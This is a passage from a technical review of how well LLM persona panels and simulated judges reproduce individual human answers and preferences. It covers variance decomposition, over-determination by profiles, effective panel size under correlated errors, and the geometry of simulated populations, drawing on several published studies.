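The *person signal* is a stable tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people across all questions. The *person-by-item signal* is a person's stable reaction to a particular question. For example, someone may like jazz more than most people but cilantro less. The table shows how much of the variance around the item means comes from each part, and how much of each stable part the personas or people's own earlier answers could predict.

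| Part | Share of the variance | Predicted by the personas | Predicted by people's earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | | |

The two stable parts add up to 61.2%, which is the ceiling for de-meaned R². The personas reached 5.3%, about 9% of that ceiling, so most of the variation they missed was stable. People's earlier answers didn't predict all of the person-by-item signal because those answers were noisy too.

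The person-by-item signal should matter even more for pairwise preferences. If the developer assigns the letters A and B at random, a general tendency to choose A is position bias. A lasting preference for short responses would appear in the person-by-item signal, because the shorter response is sometimes A and sometimes B. The signal might therefore be easier to predict than in a survey, if the profile mentions that preference.

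The survey results give some support to that idea. On ten questions about participants' own support for policies, the personas captured about a quarter of the person-by-item signal. On 29 questions outside that task, they captured less than 1%, although people's reactions to those questions were almost as stable. The profiles included demographics, personality measures, cognitive tests and economic preferences, which may have been more relevant to policy than to the other questions.

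### Longer profiles, other models and fine-tuning

Adding detail to the profiles helped only slightly. In the Megastudy, de-meaned R² rose from 0.1% with an empty persona to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full survey record. It was below 4.4% with instructions to reason step by step, with a higher temperature, and with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Missing information only partly explains the language models' low scores. Ahn and colleagues also trained a simple regression on other participants' answers to predict each person's answers from the same records. Its de-meaned R² was 9.0% in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the language models' scores. The records therefore contained useful information that the models didn't use, although the regression had the advantage of being trained on real answers to each question. The regression still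 scored far below the 61% ceiling in Twin-2K-500.

Fine-tuning on human answers made matters worse. In the Megastudy, it raised the spread of answers almost to the human level, as described earlier, but weakened the match with individuals and with the average answers:

| | Megastudy, before | Megastudy, after | Twin-2K-500, before | Twin-2K-500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal captured (points of variance) | 4.3 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
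| Correlation between simulated and human item means | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Average error in item means (0 to 100 scale) | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

Both Megastudy models ran at temperature zero, so sampling noise can't explain much of the extra spread. The fine-tuned model probably gave repeatable answers that differed between personas about as much as people's do, but were mostly wrong for the individuals they simulated. This is close to taking a real panel's answers and assigning them to the wrong people. The model could have looked like an improvement on entropy, the ratio of standard deviations and a repeat test.

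A Qwen model fine-tuned on 170 of the experiments in SocSci210 had a de-meaned R² of 7.6% on those experiments but 0.7% on the 40 it had not seen. GPT-4o-mini, without any such training, scored 1.5% on the first set and 1.8% on the second. Fine-tuning can therefore seem to work if the model is tested only on the experiments it was trained on, so a developer who tunes a judge on people's verdicts has to test it on new items.

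### When the profile explains too much

Personas can also fail to match people by following their profiles too closely. Suchecki and Florès built each of their 14,000 personas from one respondent to the European Social Survey, with 500 respondents from each of 28 countries. The profile listed 31 of the respondent's answers: their country, nine facts about their life, and how much they identified with 21 values, such as following rules or caring for nature. They then used regression to measure how well the profiles predicted the respondents' and the personas' answers to 15 other questions.

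| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that the profile explains (people's total = 1) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Variance that it doesn't explain | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Explained share of the group's own variance | 19% | 70% | 73% |
| Effective dimensions (out of 15) | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

They call this *over-determination*, meaning that the profile determines a persona's answers far more strongly than those of the people it describes. Bang and colleagues found the same pattern with political party.

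Simulated answers can be over-determined by the profile even when they vary widely. On whether children should learn obedience, both models' answers varied more than people's. The profile explained variance in the simulated answers equal to 1.22 times the *total* variance among people, compared with 0.23 times that total in people's own answers. For GPT-5-mini, two thirds of the explained variance came from one line of the profile, about following rules.

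The models tended to rely on whichever value sounded most like the question. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, the value of treating people equally accounted for 67% of what the profile explained in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 14% in people's answers, where country mattered most.

Suchecki and Florès also removed the three most influential lines for each question from 1,000 profiles. This roughly halved the variance that the profile explained in GPT-5-mini's answers and made the answers more uniform, with the most common one rising from 45% to 55% of the total. When they had earlier removed only the most influential line, the next one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. When lines were missing, the model used another cue or moved towards a common default, and did not produce a wider range of individuals.

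#### Could noise in people's answers explain the gap?

Noise makes people's answers harder to predict from any profile. The survey asked each question only once, so Suchecki and Florès couldn't measure how reliable the answers were and had to assume different levels of reliability. For a typical question, noise would account for the whole gap between people and GPT-5-mini only if the reliability of people's answers were as low as 0.22.

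The reliability of 0.61 from Twin-2K-500 is a rough guide, although it comes from different people and questions. At that reliability, the profile would explain about 31% of people's stable variance, compared with 88% of GPT-5-mini's. About 0.42 units of people's stable variance would remain unexplained. The equivalent for GPT-5-mini is about 0.05, after subtracting the noise between repeats (0.098) from the unexplained variance (0.147).

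Noise makes a bigger difference to the number of dimensions. This statistic, the *participation ratio*, shows how many independent patterns the answers contain. For *K* questions, it equals

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × average squared correlation between two questions)

It is *K* if the answers to different questions are unrelated and 1 if they all move together. The ratios in the table correspond to a typical correlation of about 0.20 between two questions for people and 0.36 to 0.38 for the models.

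Suchecki and Florès treat reliability and dimensionality as separate issues, but noise weakens correlations and so raises the participation ratio. If reliability is 0.61 for people and 0.83 for GPT-5-mini on every question, removing the noise would leave about six dimensions for people and four for the model. The difference would remain, but it would be much smaller than in the table.

### How stereotypes raise the between-persona share

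GPT-5-mini's high between-persona variance share, 0.83 on average, is not a sign of distinct individuals, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of 1,000 people say in their profiles that they like short answers. Given a short response and a long one, 70% of this group and 30% of the other group prefer the short one. Everyone would give the same answer if asked again.

Every persona in a stereotyped panel gives its group's majority answer. A mixed panel has the right proportion of dissenters in each group, but the developer has chosen them at random.

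| | People | Stereotyped panel | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the short response | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Between-persona variance share | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance that the profile explains | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| Personas that match their real person | | 70% | 58% |
| Within-item correlation | | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Correlation between two such items | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |

The stereotyped panel has the human label distribution and a perfect variance share, yet members of the same group never disagree. It also does better than the mixed panel on both matched-person scores. If a developer knows only a person's group, the best guess is the group's majority answer. Making that guess for everyone removes the minority answers within each group.

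Predicting individuals well and representing the population well can therefore require different answers from the same profile. To detect stereotyping, the developer has to compare the panel with real people on how much of the variance in answers the profile explains, or on how strongly answers to different items are correlated.

A model can stereotype a persona based on a real person without making the best guess about that person's answers. In the study by Suchecki and Florès, predictions from a regression trained on other respondents' answers correlated at 0.44 with people's actual answers, compared with 0.28 and 0.26 for the models. The models followed the profile closely but gave its details the wrong weight.

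### GPT-4o and the people it played

Kirk and colleagues ran the most direct test of persona-conditioned preference judges, in which GPT-4o played the returning PRISM participants. For each participant, GPT-4o received a profile with their demographics and their own descriptions of their values and what they wanted from AI. In one condition, it read the participant's four conversations with different chatbots and ranked them. In the other, it held its own four conversations as the participant and ranked those.

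The researchers measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of conversation pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Each ranking covered four conversations, which make six pairs. As a benchmark, the researchers also turned each participant's 0-to-100 ratings of the conversations into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the participant gave directly.

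| Compared with the participant's ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, participant's conversations | 0.22 | about 61% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, its own conversations | 0.11 | about 56% | 32% |
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | about 79% | 69% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |

GPT-4o did better than chance but much worse than the benchmark. The benchmark isn't a true ceiling. Participants gave their ratings and rankings in the same sitting, so memory and mood could make the two agree more than answers given days apart would, though the difference in format could reduce agreement.

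As in the surveys, a judge could do about as well by ignoring the person. The paper's estimates imply that participants ranked the most popular chatbot first about a third of the time, so always naming that chatbot would have matched the participant's favorite about as often as GPT-4o did after its own conversations.

The 40% in the other condition is better, but the profile may not be the reason, because the conversations given to GPT-4o also showed which ones had gone well. Each participant held different conversations, so this effect could not be removed by subtracting each conversation's average human rating. If GPT-4o ranked the same conversations again with the profiles shuffled between participants, the change in its results would show how much the persona contributed.

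Shared tastes help explain how the panel reproduced the chatbots' overall popularity so well while missing individuals' choices. People and GPT-4o both tended to prefer longer, more specific and more flattering responses. But GPT-4o's rankings also depended strongly on the order of the conversations, especially when it ranked its own conversations. It ranked the first conversation best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. The researchers randomized the order for each trial, so this bias mostly cancelled out in the totals, but it added an error unrelated to the person to each individual ranking.

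GPT-4o's conversations were also more alike than people's. Given the same instructions about what to discuss, simulated users often raised general policy debates, such as universal basic income or remote work. Only the real participants brought up abortion, UK immigration and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The difference in variety was greatest when the subject was emotional wellbeing. This similarity in what simulated users write may not carry over to how they judge. But if a developer lets the personas write the prompts, those prompts may leave out subjects that divide people.

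### Simulating a judge from past verdicts

He and colleagues tried to simulate individual raters with examples of their past verdicts instead of a persona. They recruited 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of responses. Twenty-one judged helpfulness and 21 judged harmlessness, with ten people doing both. Each person judged 100 pairs per task and could answer A, B or neutral. The examples came from 40 of these 100 judgments, and the other 60 were used for testing.

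Averaged over four models and all types and numbers of examples, the simulated judges matched the person's verdict on 48.0% of harmlessness items and 51.0% of helpfulness items. The same models without examples matched 45.2% and 49.6%. On items where at least two of the three annotators agreed, He and colleagues also tested several simple predictions:

| Prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
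| The most common label overall | 45% | 34% |
| The person's own most common label | 50% | 46% |
| Simulated judge | 49% | 53% |
| The item's majority label | 80% | 77% |

Always predicting a person's most common label did about as well as the simulated judge. The simulated judge did slightly worse on harmlessness and slightly better on helpfulness, but neither difference was statistically significant on the full set of items.

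Each person's own verdict is one of the three that determine the majority label, which inflates the label's large apparent lead over the simulated judge. If three people chose at random among three equally likely labels, each would still match the majority 71% of the time on items that had one. The 80% and 77% are therefore a poor guide to how well other people's verdicts predict a person's choice. A fair version would leave out the verdict being predicted, as the average-answer baseline of Ahn and colleagues does.

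He and colleagues looked for signs of individual taste on the items where a person disagreed with the majority. The simulated judge gave the person's exact label on 37% of these items for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness. They point out that always predicting the majority label would score zero on these items by definition. Random guessing among three labels would score 33%, though, so this result alone is weak evidence that the judge had learned anyone's tastes.

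The simulated judge also departed from the majority more often when the person it simulated did. This could happen without any information about the person, because both people and models disagree more on items that are hard to judge.

The earlier control, which used other annotators' examples, is stronger evidence because it works much like a shuffle. It lowered accuracy from 47.7% to 45.0% on harmlessness and from 51.5% to 47.1% on helpfulness, so what the judge had learned about each person raised accuracy by about three or four percentage points.

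The kind of example mattered too. Some examples included the annotator's spoken explanation of the verdict. With eight of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 58.1% accuracy on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, eight or nine points above always predicting the person's most common label. The researchers recommended this setting out of 64, so its lead is probably partly luck. Adding records of how annotators clicked and moved through the task usually lowered accuracy.

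One difference between annotators did carry over between tasks. Among the ten people who did both, those who often chose neutral for helpfulness also tended to do so for harmlessness (a correlation of 0.73). Like the person signal in surveys, this reflects a general habit in using the labels more than a preference for particular responses. The simulated judges still chose neutral too rarely, recovering 36% of people's neutral verdicts on harmlessness and 24% on helpfulness.

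### Which survey findings hold for preference judges?

Preference studies support the main survey finding that simulated judges can reproduce a group's overall preferences while predicting individuals poorly. They also support the need for simple baselines. The experiments by Kirk and colleagues and by He and colleagues did not test four of the more detailed findings.

| Finding from surveys | Evidence from preference judging |
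|---|---|
| Totals match people much better than individual answers do | Supported by Kirk and colleagues |
| A simple prediction does about as well as the simulation | Supported by He and colleagues, with past verdicts instead of personas |
| Information about the right person helps a little | Supported by He and colleagues, again with past verdicts |
| Most of what the simulation misses is stable | Not tested |
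| The profile explains too much of the variance | Not tested |
| Answers to different items are too strongly correlated | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning can add spread but lose individual tastes | Not tested |

The missing tests need data that neither experiment collected. In the experiment by He and colleagues, three people judged each item, but nobody was asked to judge it again, so the researchers can't say how much of the remaining error was noise. Kirk and colleagues had detailed profiles of their participants, but no two participants ranked the same conversations. To measure over-determination in preference judges, a developer would need people with known profiles to all judge the same items, and at least some of them to judge those items again later, to separate lasting tastes from noise.

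## How many independent judges is the panel worth?

The main reason to use a panel is that the average of many independent votes is steadier than a single vote. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, adding more of them helps much less. The effective panel size is the number of independent judges whose average vote would be as steady as the panel's. The most common version of this measure depends on how strongly the judges' errors are correlated.

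### Counting votes when mistakes overlap

Suppose *n* judges vote on items with known correct answers. A judge's error on an item is 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, assume all the judges are wrong equally often, so each judge's error has the same variance *v* across items. Let *r* be the average correlation between two judges' errors.

1. The share of judges who are wrong on an item is the average of their *n* errors. Its variance is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *n*².
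2. The sum contains *n* variances, each equal to *v*, and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, which average *rv*.
3. The variance of the share is therefore (*v*/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), a formula that *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also uses.
4. For *m* independent judges, the variance would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

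*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges with an average error correlation *r* of 0.391 have an effective number of votes, or *binary-error size*, of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128, or 2.18. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

These figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Its panel contained nine models from seven developers, and none of the models had a persona. Three of its four tasks came from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels per item, and the most common human label counted as correct. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and in AlphaNLI they chose the more plausible explanation of an event. The fourth task was RewardBench, where they chose the better of two responses. Each task had 1,000 items.

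| Task | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel's majority | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best judge roughly matched or beat the panel on every task, although a developer would need the correct answers to identify it. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were unrelated, fewer than one such item would be expected. The study estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, 22 points more than the real panel.

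People's errors overlap too. In the study, ten human labels drawn at random for each ChaosNLI item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, even though the draws were independent. A random label is much more likely to differ from the majority on an item that divides people than on an easy one, so errors cluster on the divisive items. Some of the correlation between models must have the same cause, but it can't explain most of the gap, because the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

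A higher binary-error size doesn't always mean a better panel. Suppose nine judges choose between two labels, each is wrong 30% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.391. If the developer flips a random 25% of the verdicts, as AlpacaFarm did, the covariance between errors falls to a quarter of its value. The correlation drops to 0.086 and the size rises from 2.2 to 5.3, even though each judge is now wrong 40% of the time.

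### Three sizes from the same votes

Many preference items have no correct answer. For these items, the binary-error size counts every minority opinion as a mistake, including those a persona is supposed to hold. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, avoided this by comparing a panel with the full human label distribution. Their 32 models came from ten developers, had no personas and gave one answer per item at temperature zero. The models judged 1,000 items from each of the three ChaosNLI tasks. A slightly different panel of 32 models judged whether 1,000 online comments were toxic.

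Li and colleagues calculated two new sizes by asking how many random human labels per item would score the same as the panel.

The *distributional-error size* is the number of random human labels that would have the same average squared distance from the human label distribution as the panel. If *p*ₖ is the share of people who choose label *k* and *q*ₖ is the panel's share, the squared distance on an item is Σₖ (*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ)². This distance averages 1 − Σₖ *p*ₖ² for one random human label and 1/*m* of that for *m* labels. On MNLI, the average squared distance is 0.454 for one human label and 0.197 for the panel, so the panel is worth 0.454/0.197, or 2.30, human labels.

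The *spectral size* measures how much judges vary in the ways they depart from people. For each judge, Li and colleagues recorded the difference between the judge's answer and the human shares on every item. They then compared these differences between judges using a similarity score that works like a correlation. They summarized the scores with the participation ratio defined earlier for survey questions, replacing questions with judges and correlations with similarities.

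On MNLI, the average squared similarity was 0.212, which gives a ratio of 32 / (1 + 31 × 0.212), or 4.23. The spectral size, here 4.24, is the number of random human labels per item that would have the same ratio.

| Size of the 32-model panel | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary-error | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Distributional-error | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
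| Spectral | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The spectral size is 1.7 to 1.9 times the distributional-error size on every task, so saying a panel is "worth four people" means little without naming the statistic. All three sizes are small for a panel of 32 judges. If more models like those already on the panel were added, the distributional-error sizes for the ChaosNLI tasks would level off at 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66, and 32 judges already reach at least 94% of those limits.

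### More variety, worse match

A panel can gain spectral diversity while its judgments move further from people's. Li and colleagues constructed an example that compares two panels of four judges on items where people split 50/50. One panel is two pairs of clones, with the pairs unrelated to each other. In the other, every judge partly resembles every other.

| | Two pairs of clones | Four partly similar judges |
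|---|---|---|
| Similarity between two judges | 1 within a pair, 0 otherwise | 0.5 |
| Average similarity | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average squared similarity | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 2.29 |
| Squared distance from people | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Distributional-error size | 2 | 1.6 |

Squaring turns 0.5 into 0.25 but leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so the partly similar judges appear more diverse. The squared distance from people depends on the similarities before squaring, and these are higher on average for the partly similar judges. Their votes therefore cancel out less often, and their vote shares are further from 50/50.

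Squaring also removes the sign of each correlation. If a panel consists of two unrelated pairs of judges, and the members of each pair always vote against each other, the participation ratio is again 2, but the panel splits 50/50 on every item and matches people exactly.

The spectral size also does not measure how far each judge is from people. A judge that is often wrong in an unusual way adds variety but may pull the panel's shares away from the human ones. Li and colleagues ranked panels of equal size by participation ratio and by closeness to people. The two rankings were almost the same on MNLI (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98) but much less similar on AlphaNLI (0.22 to 0.42). Adjusting for the individual judges' distance from people raised the AlphaNLI correlations to at least 0.94.

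Choosing judges for variety can still help. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two with less accurate ones whose errors overlapped less with those of the other judges. In all eight cases, they found a replacement that raised the spectral size by at least 25%, improved the match with people and slightly improved accuracy. They selected and scored these panels on the same items, so the gains on new items could be smaller.

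### Full marks for noise

In the noise toy panel, each persona's answer is an independent draw from the human label distribution. The distributional-error and spectral sizes both use such draws as their unit, so the panel of 1,000 personas is worth 1,000 people on both measures, apart from chance variation. This is true even though no persona has a lasting opinion that differs from the others'.

The stable panel's score depends on whether the same personas dissent on every item. The table shows one version in which the 300 dissenters change at random between items and another in which the same 300 personas always dissent. An answer counts as an error if it differs from the majority answer.

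| Size | Clones | Noise | Stable, changing minority | Stable, fixed minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary-error | Undefined | 1,000 | No limit | Undefined |
| Distributional-error | 2.3 | 1,000 | No limit | No limit |
| Spectral | 1 | 1,000 | About 1,000 | 1 |

Both stable panels reproduce the 70/30 split exactly, so no finite random sample of people could match their distributional error. But the panel with a fixed minority has a spectral size of 1, the same as the clones, because its two camps always differ from the human shares in exactly opposite directions. The misassigned panel scores the same as the stable panel it came from, because none of these sizes depends on which persona gave which answers.

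The noise panel reaches the maximum effective size for binary errors only because every toy item has the same 70/30 split. On real items, the independent human draws in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an effective size well below ten because some items were more divisive than others. The distributional-error and spectral sizes already account for this variation, so they would give a noise panel the maximum size on real items too.

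The clones' distributional-error size of 2.3 depends on how evenly people are split. If a share *p* of people prefer one of two responses, any number of clones that all choose it are worth *p*/(1 − *p*) people, which is 2.3 when the split is 70/30 and nine when it is 90/10. A size of two or three therefore doesn't show that a panel contains two or three points of view.

A similar measure exists for surveys. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used sixteen models to estimate the percentage of a population that would choose each answer. Across 961 questions, each model was as accurate as a random sample of between 6 and 23 respondents. All sixteen combined were only as accurate as a sample of 25, but would have matched a sample of 207 if their errors had been unrelated. An earlier measure, in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*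 (2025), also falls as the simulated distribution moves away from the real one.

Thirteen of the models, including the best one, stated percentages directly, without simulating individuals. The three smallest each answered as a single respondent, and the researchers calculated percentages from the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options. If a developer drew 1,000 random answers from the best model's percentages, the resulting noise panel would still be worth about 22 respondents. In the same study, simulating sixteen personas did not consistently beat asking for the percentages. A good score on this measure is therefore not evidence that personas contribute anything.

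### Another prompt or another model?

The panels described so far vary the model, while a panel of persona-conditioned judges usually keeps one model and varies the prompt. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) varied both. Its judges decided whether a product description supported a stated fact, such as a laptop stand's color. Seven models from different developers each used three prompts, which made 21 judges for 12,726 products. The prompts differed in structure, examples and instructions, but none described a person with particular tastes.

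The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 when the two judges were the same model with different prompts, and 0.34 when they were different models. The effective votes below are calculated from these correlations.

| | One model, three prompts | Three models, one prompt |
|---|---|---|
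| Error correlation | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Effective votes from three judges | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Limit with any number of judges | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 89.9% | 91.8% |

A single judge averaged 88.0%, so two more models improved accuracy about twice as much as two more prompts. All 21 judges together reached 95.2%, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Part of the panel's advantage comes from how the data was labeled, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted 89% of the reference labels without expert review when the panel's majority agreed with the data generator's label.

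Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), models from three developers predicted share price movements. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so together they were worth 1.03 independent votes.

Changing the prompt can change many answers without making them much more independent. Li and colleagues reordered the answer options for one judge at a time. In 86 of 91 comparisons, the judge's new answers resembled the rest of the panel's more than if the same proportion had changed at random.

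No published study appears to report an effective panel size for judges that share one model and differ in demographic persona. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* lists persona prompts among the changes that might affect the correlation but does not test them. The closest direct measurement is in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), where GPT-5.5 Chat played a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert checking whether evidence supported a claim. The correlations between the roles' errors were 0.52, 0.65 and 0.86 for the three pairs. By the formula above, the three roles are worth about 1.3 independent judges. These roles describe ways of checking evidence, not people with different preferences. They also read one another's arguments before their final verdicts, which may have made their errors more alike.

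Pairwise agreement allows another rough estimate. If there are two labels, each judge is wrong on a share *ε* of items, and two judges disagree on a share *D* of them, their error correlation is

1 − *D* / (2*ε*(1 − *ε*))

The 31 personas that Upravitelev and colleagues ran on Qwen3 14B agreed on roughly 86% of story comparisons. If each persona was wrong on 20% to 40% of items, the whole panel is worth between 1.4 and 1.7 independent judges by the formula. That estimate may be slightly too low for single answers, because the study kept only each persona's most common answer, which removed noise that would have weakened the correlation. Personas might also differ more on questions of taste than on this task, which had correct answers.

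### The shape of a simulated population

An effective panel size reduces all the verdicts to one number. Xiao and colleagues instead looked at how the personas' answers are arranged relative to one another. Eight models answered a 44-question personality test for 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each. The answers were on a 5-point scale, so each persona's 44 answers can be treated as a point in 44-dimensional space, where personas that answer alike lie close together. Xiao and colleagues used three measures to compare these points with those of 2,058 real people from Twin-2K-500.

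*Coverage* is the share of real people who have at least one persona nearby. A persona counts as nearby if it falls inside a sphere centered on the person and just large enough to reach a fixed number of the nearest other real people.

*Uniformity* shows whether the personas form clusters. The researchers measured it with the Hopkins statistic, which compares the distances from random locations to the nearest persona with the distances from personas to their nearest neighbors. The statistic is the sum of the first set of distances divided by the sum of both sets. It is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters, because most random locations are then far from any persona.

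*Local dimensionality* estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in around each persona. Doubling the search distance doubles the number of neighbors on a line, quadruples it on a flat surface, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in *d* dimensions, so the dimensionality can be estimated from how quickly the distances to successive neighbors increase.

The table shows five of the eight models and the inverse Simpson index, which measures the range of their answers. HER, CoSER and MiniMax-M2-Her had extra training for role-play.

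| | Coverage | Hopkins statistic | Local dimensionality | Answers effectively used (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.58 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 |

No model matched people on all three measures. Qwen3-4B had the highest coverage but only half the human dimensionality. MiniMax-M2-Her was closest to people on uniformity and exceeded them on dimensionality, but hardly any real person had one of its personas nearby.

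Seven of the eight models used a narrower range of answers than people did. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the neutral answer 84% of the time and never chose 2 or 4. But on 131 moral questions, the same model had the widest range of the eight (4.27), while Qwen3-4B had the narrowest (1.20). No human answers were available for the moral questions, so a wide range there isn't necessarily realistic.

Coverage reflects both the models' failings and the choice of personas, which were not copies of the real participants. The participants were all American, while the personas came from several countries and had randomly combined attributes. Even a perfect simulation of these personas might leave some Americans without a close neighbor.

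#### Exaggerated personalities

Each persona's profile included a low, neutral or high level for each of the five traits that the test measures. A model that used only those levels would sort the personas into at most 243 (3⁵) groups, which may explain much of the clustering.

Xiao and colleagues measured polarization as the gap between the average scores of high and low personas, divided by the standard deviation within the groups (*Cohen's d*). This value was above 6 whenever a model's scores closely followed the assigned levels (rank correlation above 0.9). For Qwen3-32B it was 13.7. The researchers note that differences between human groups are usually between 0.1 and 0.5, and that psychologists call a value of 2 "huge".

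That comparison overstates the problem because the simulated groups were defined by the trait itself. If real people's scores on a trait follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4.1 on the same measure. By that standard, Qwen3-4B's gap of 4.2 is unremarkable, but a gap of 13.7 is still more than three times as large as it should be.

#### Does adding personas help?

To test whether larger panels would fill the gaps, the researchers drew random subsets of 50 to 1,100 personas. Coverage and dimensionality rose quickly to a plateau for people, but grew slowly for the models and stayed far below the human level. The Hopkins statistic moved further from 0.5 as the panels grew because the new personas mostly joined existing clusters.

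Further training on role-play didn't solve this either. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on literary characters, had a coverage of 0.16, compared with 0.47 for the original model. The study didn't include large proprietary models such as GPT or Claude, which might behave differently.

### Why random answers can look rich

If personas differ only in sociability, and sociability determines all 44 of their answers, their points lie along a line and the local dimensionality is about 1. Adding independent random noise to every answer moves the points off the line in up to 44 unrelated directions, so each persona's nearest neighbors are scattered in all of them. Local dimensionality rises even though the personas still differ only in sociability.

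The noise can also push personas out of the region where real people are found. Real people's answers to related questions tend to go together, and independent noise breaks up those patterns. With a standard deviation of half a point per question, two answer sheets from the same persona would typically be √(44 × 2 × 0.5²), or about 4.7 points, apart. We would therefore expect a model that answers partly at random to show high dimensionality with low coverage.

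Noise also raises other measures of variety. A model that chose every answer at random would use all five options equally, and its participation ratio across the 44 questions would be close to 44. Noise raised the ratio in the same way, though less, for the survey answers that Suchecki and Florès analysed.

MiniMax-M2-Her fits this pattern. Its trait scores had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the assigned levels, the lowest of the eight models. Each persona also wrote three self-introductions, which the researchers measured for features such as vocabulary and emotional tone. For MiniMax-M2-Her, differences between personas accounted for an average of 17% of the variance in these features, and the other 83% was variation between introductions by the same persona. For Qwen3-4B, differences between personas accounted for an average of 51%.

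Each persona took the personality test only once, and the introductions were a different task, so the share of noise in the test answers is unknown. The researchers could estimate it by having each persona take the test several times, then recalculate the dimensionality from each persona's average answers. If most of the 22.3 dimensions came from noise, the figure should fall as the number of repeats increases.

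## How many personas, items and repeats does a sound measurement need?

A simulated panel can return thousands of verdicts and still provide little evidence if they come from only a few personas and items. Repeats show how much of the variation is noise, but each one uses a call that could have gone to a new persona or item. The best way to divide calls among personas, items and repeats depends on which statistic the developer wants to estimate.

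### Thousands of verdicts, few of them independent

Suppose 100 personas each judge 60 items once, and 80% of the 6,000 verdicts favor the longer response. If the verdicts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 6,000), or about 0.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 79% to 81%.

But all 60 verdicts from one persona share that persona's taste for length, and all 100 verdicts on one item share whatever makes its longer response good or bad. A simple model of a verdict has a part for each:

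*X* = *μ* + *a* + *b* + *ε*

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a* belongs to the persona, *b* belongs to the item, and *ε* is everything else. With *P* personas and *I* items, the variance of the average verdict is

Var(*a*)/*P* + Var(*b*)/*I* + Var(*ε*)/*PI*

If the total variance of 0.16 consists of 0.01 for personas, 0.03 for items and 0.12 for the rest, the standard error is 2.5 points and the interval runs from 75% to 85%. About four fifths of the uncertainty comes from having only 60 items, so adding personas would hardly narrow the interval.

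The error can be far larger in big datasets. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, analyzed about 100 million Netflix film ratings. Treating the ratings as independent would understate the variance due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,200.

The same mistake makes comparisons between AI systems look more certain than they are. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* simulated two models, one slightly worse than the other, and scored both against the human safety ratings in DICES-350. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew raters separately for each item, and 0.045 when it kept each rater's answers together across items.

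### Resampling both personas and items

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the original one. For a panel, the developer can resample personas and items separately:

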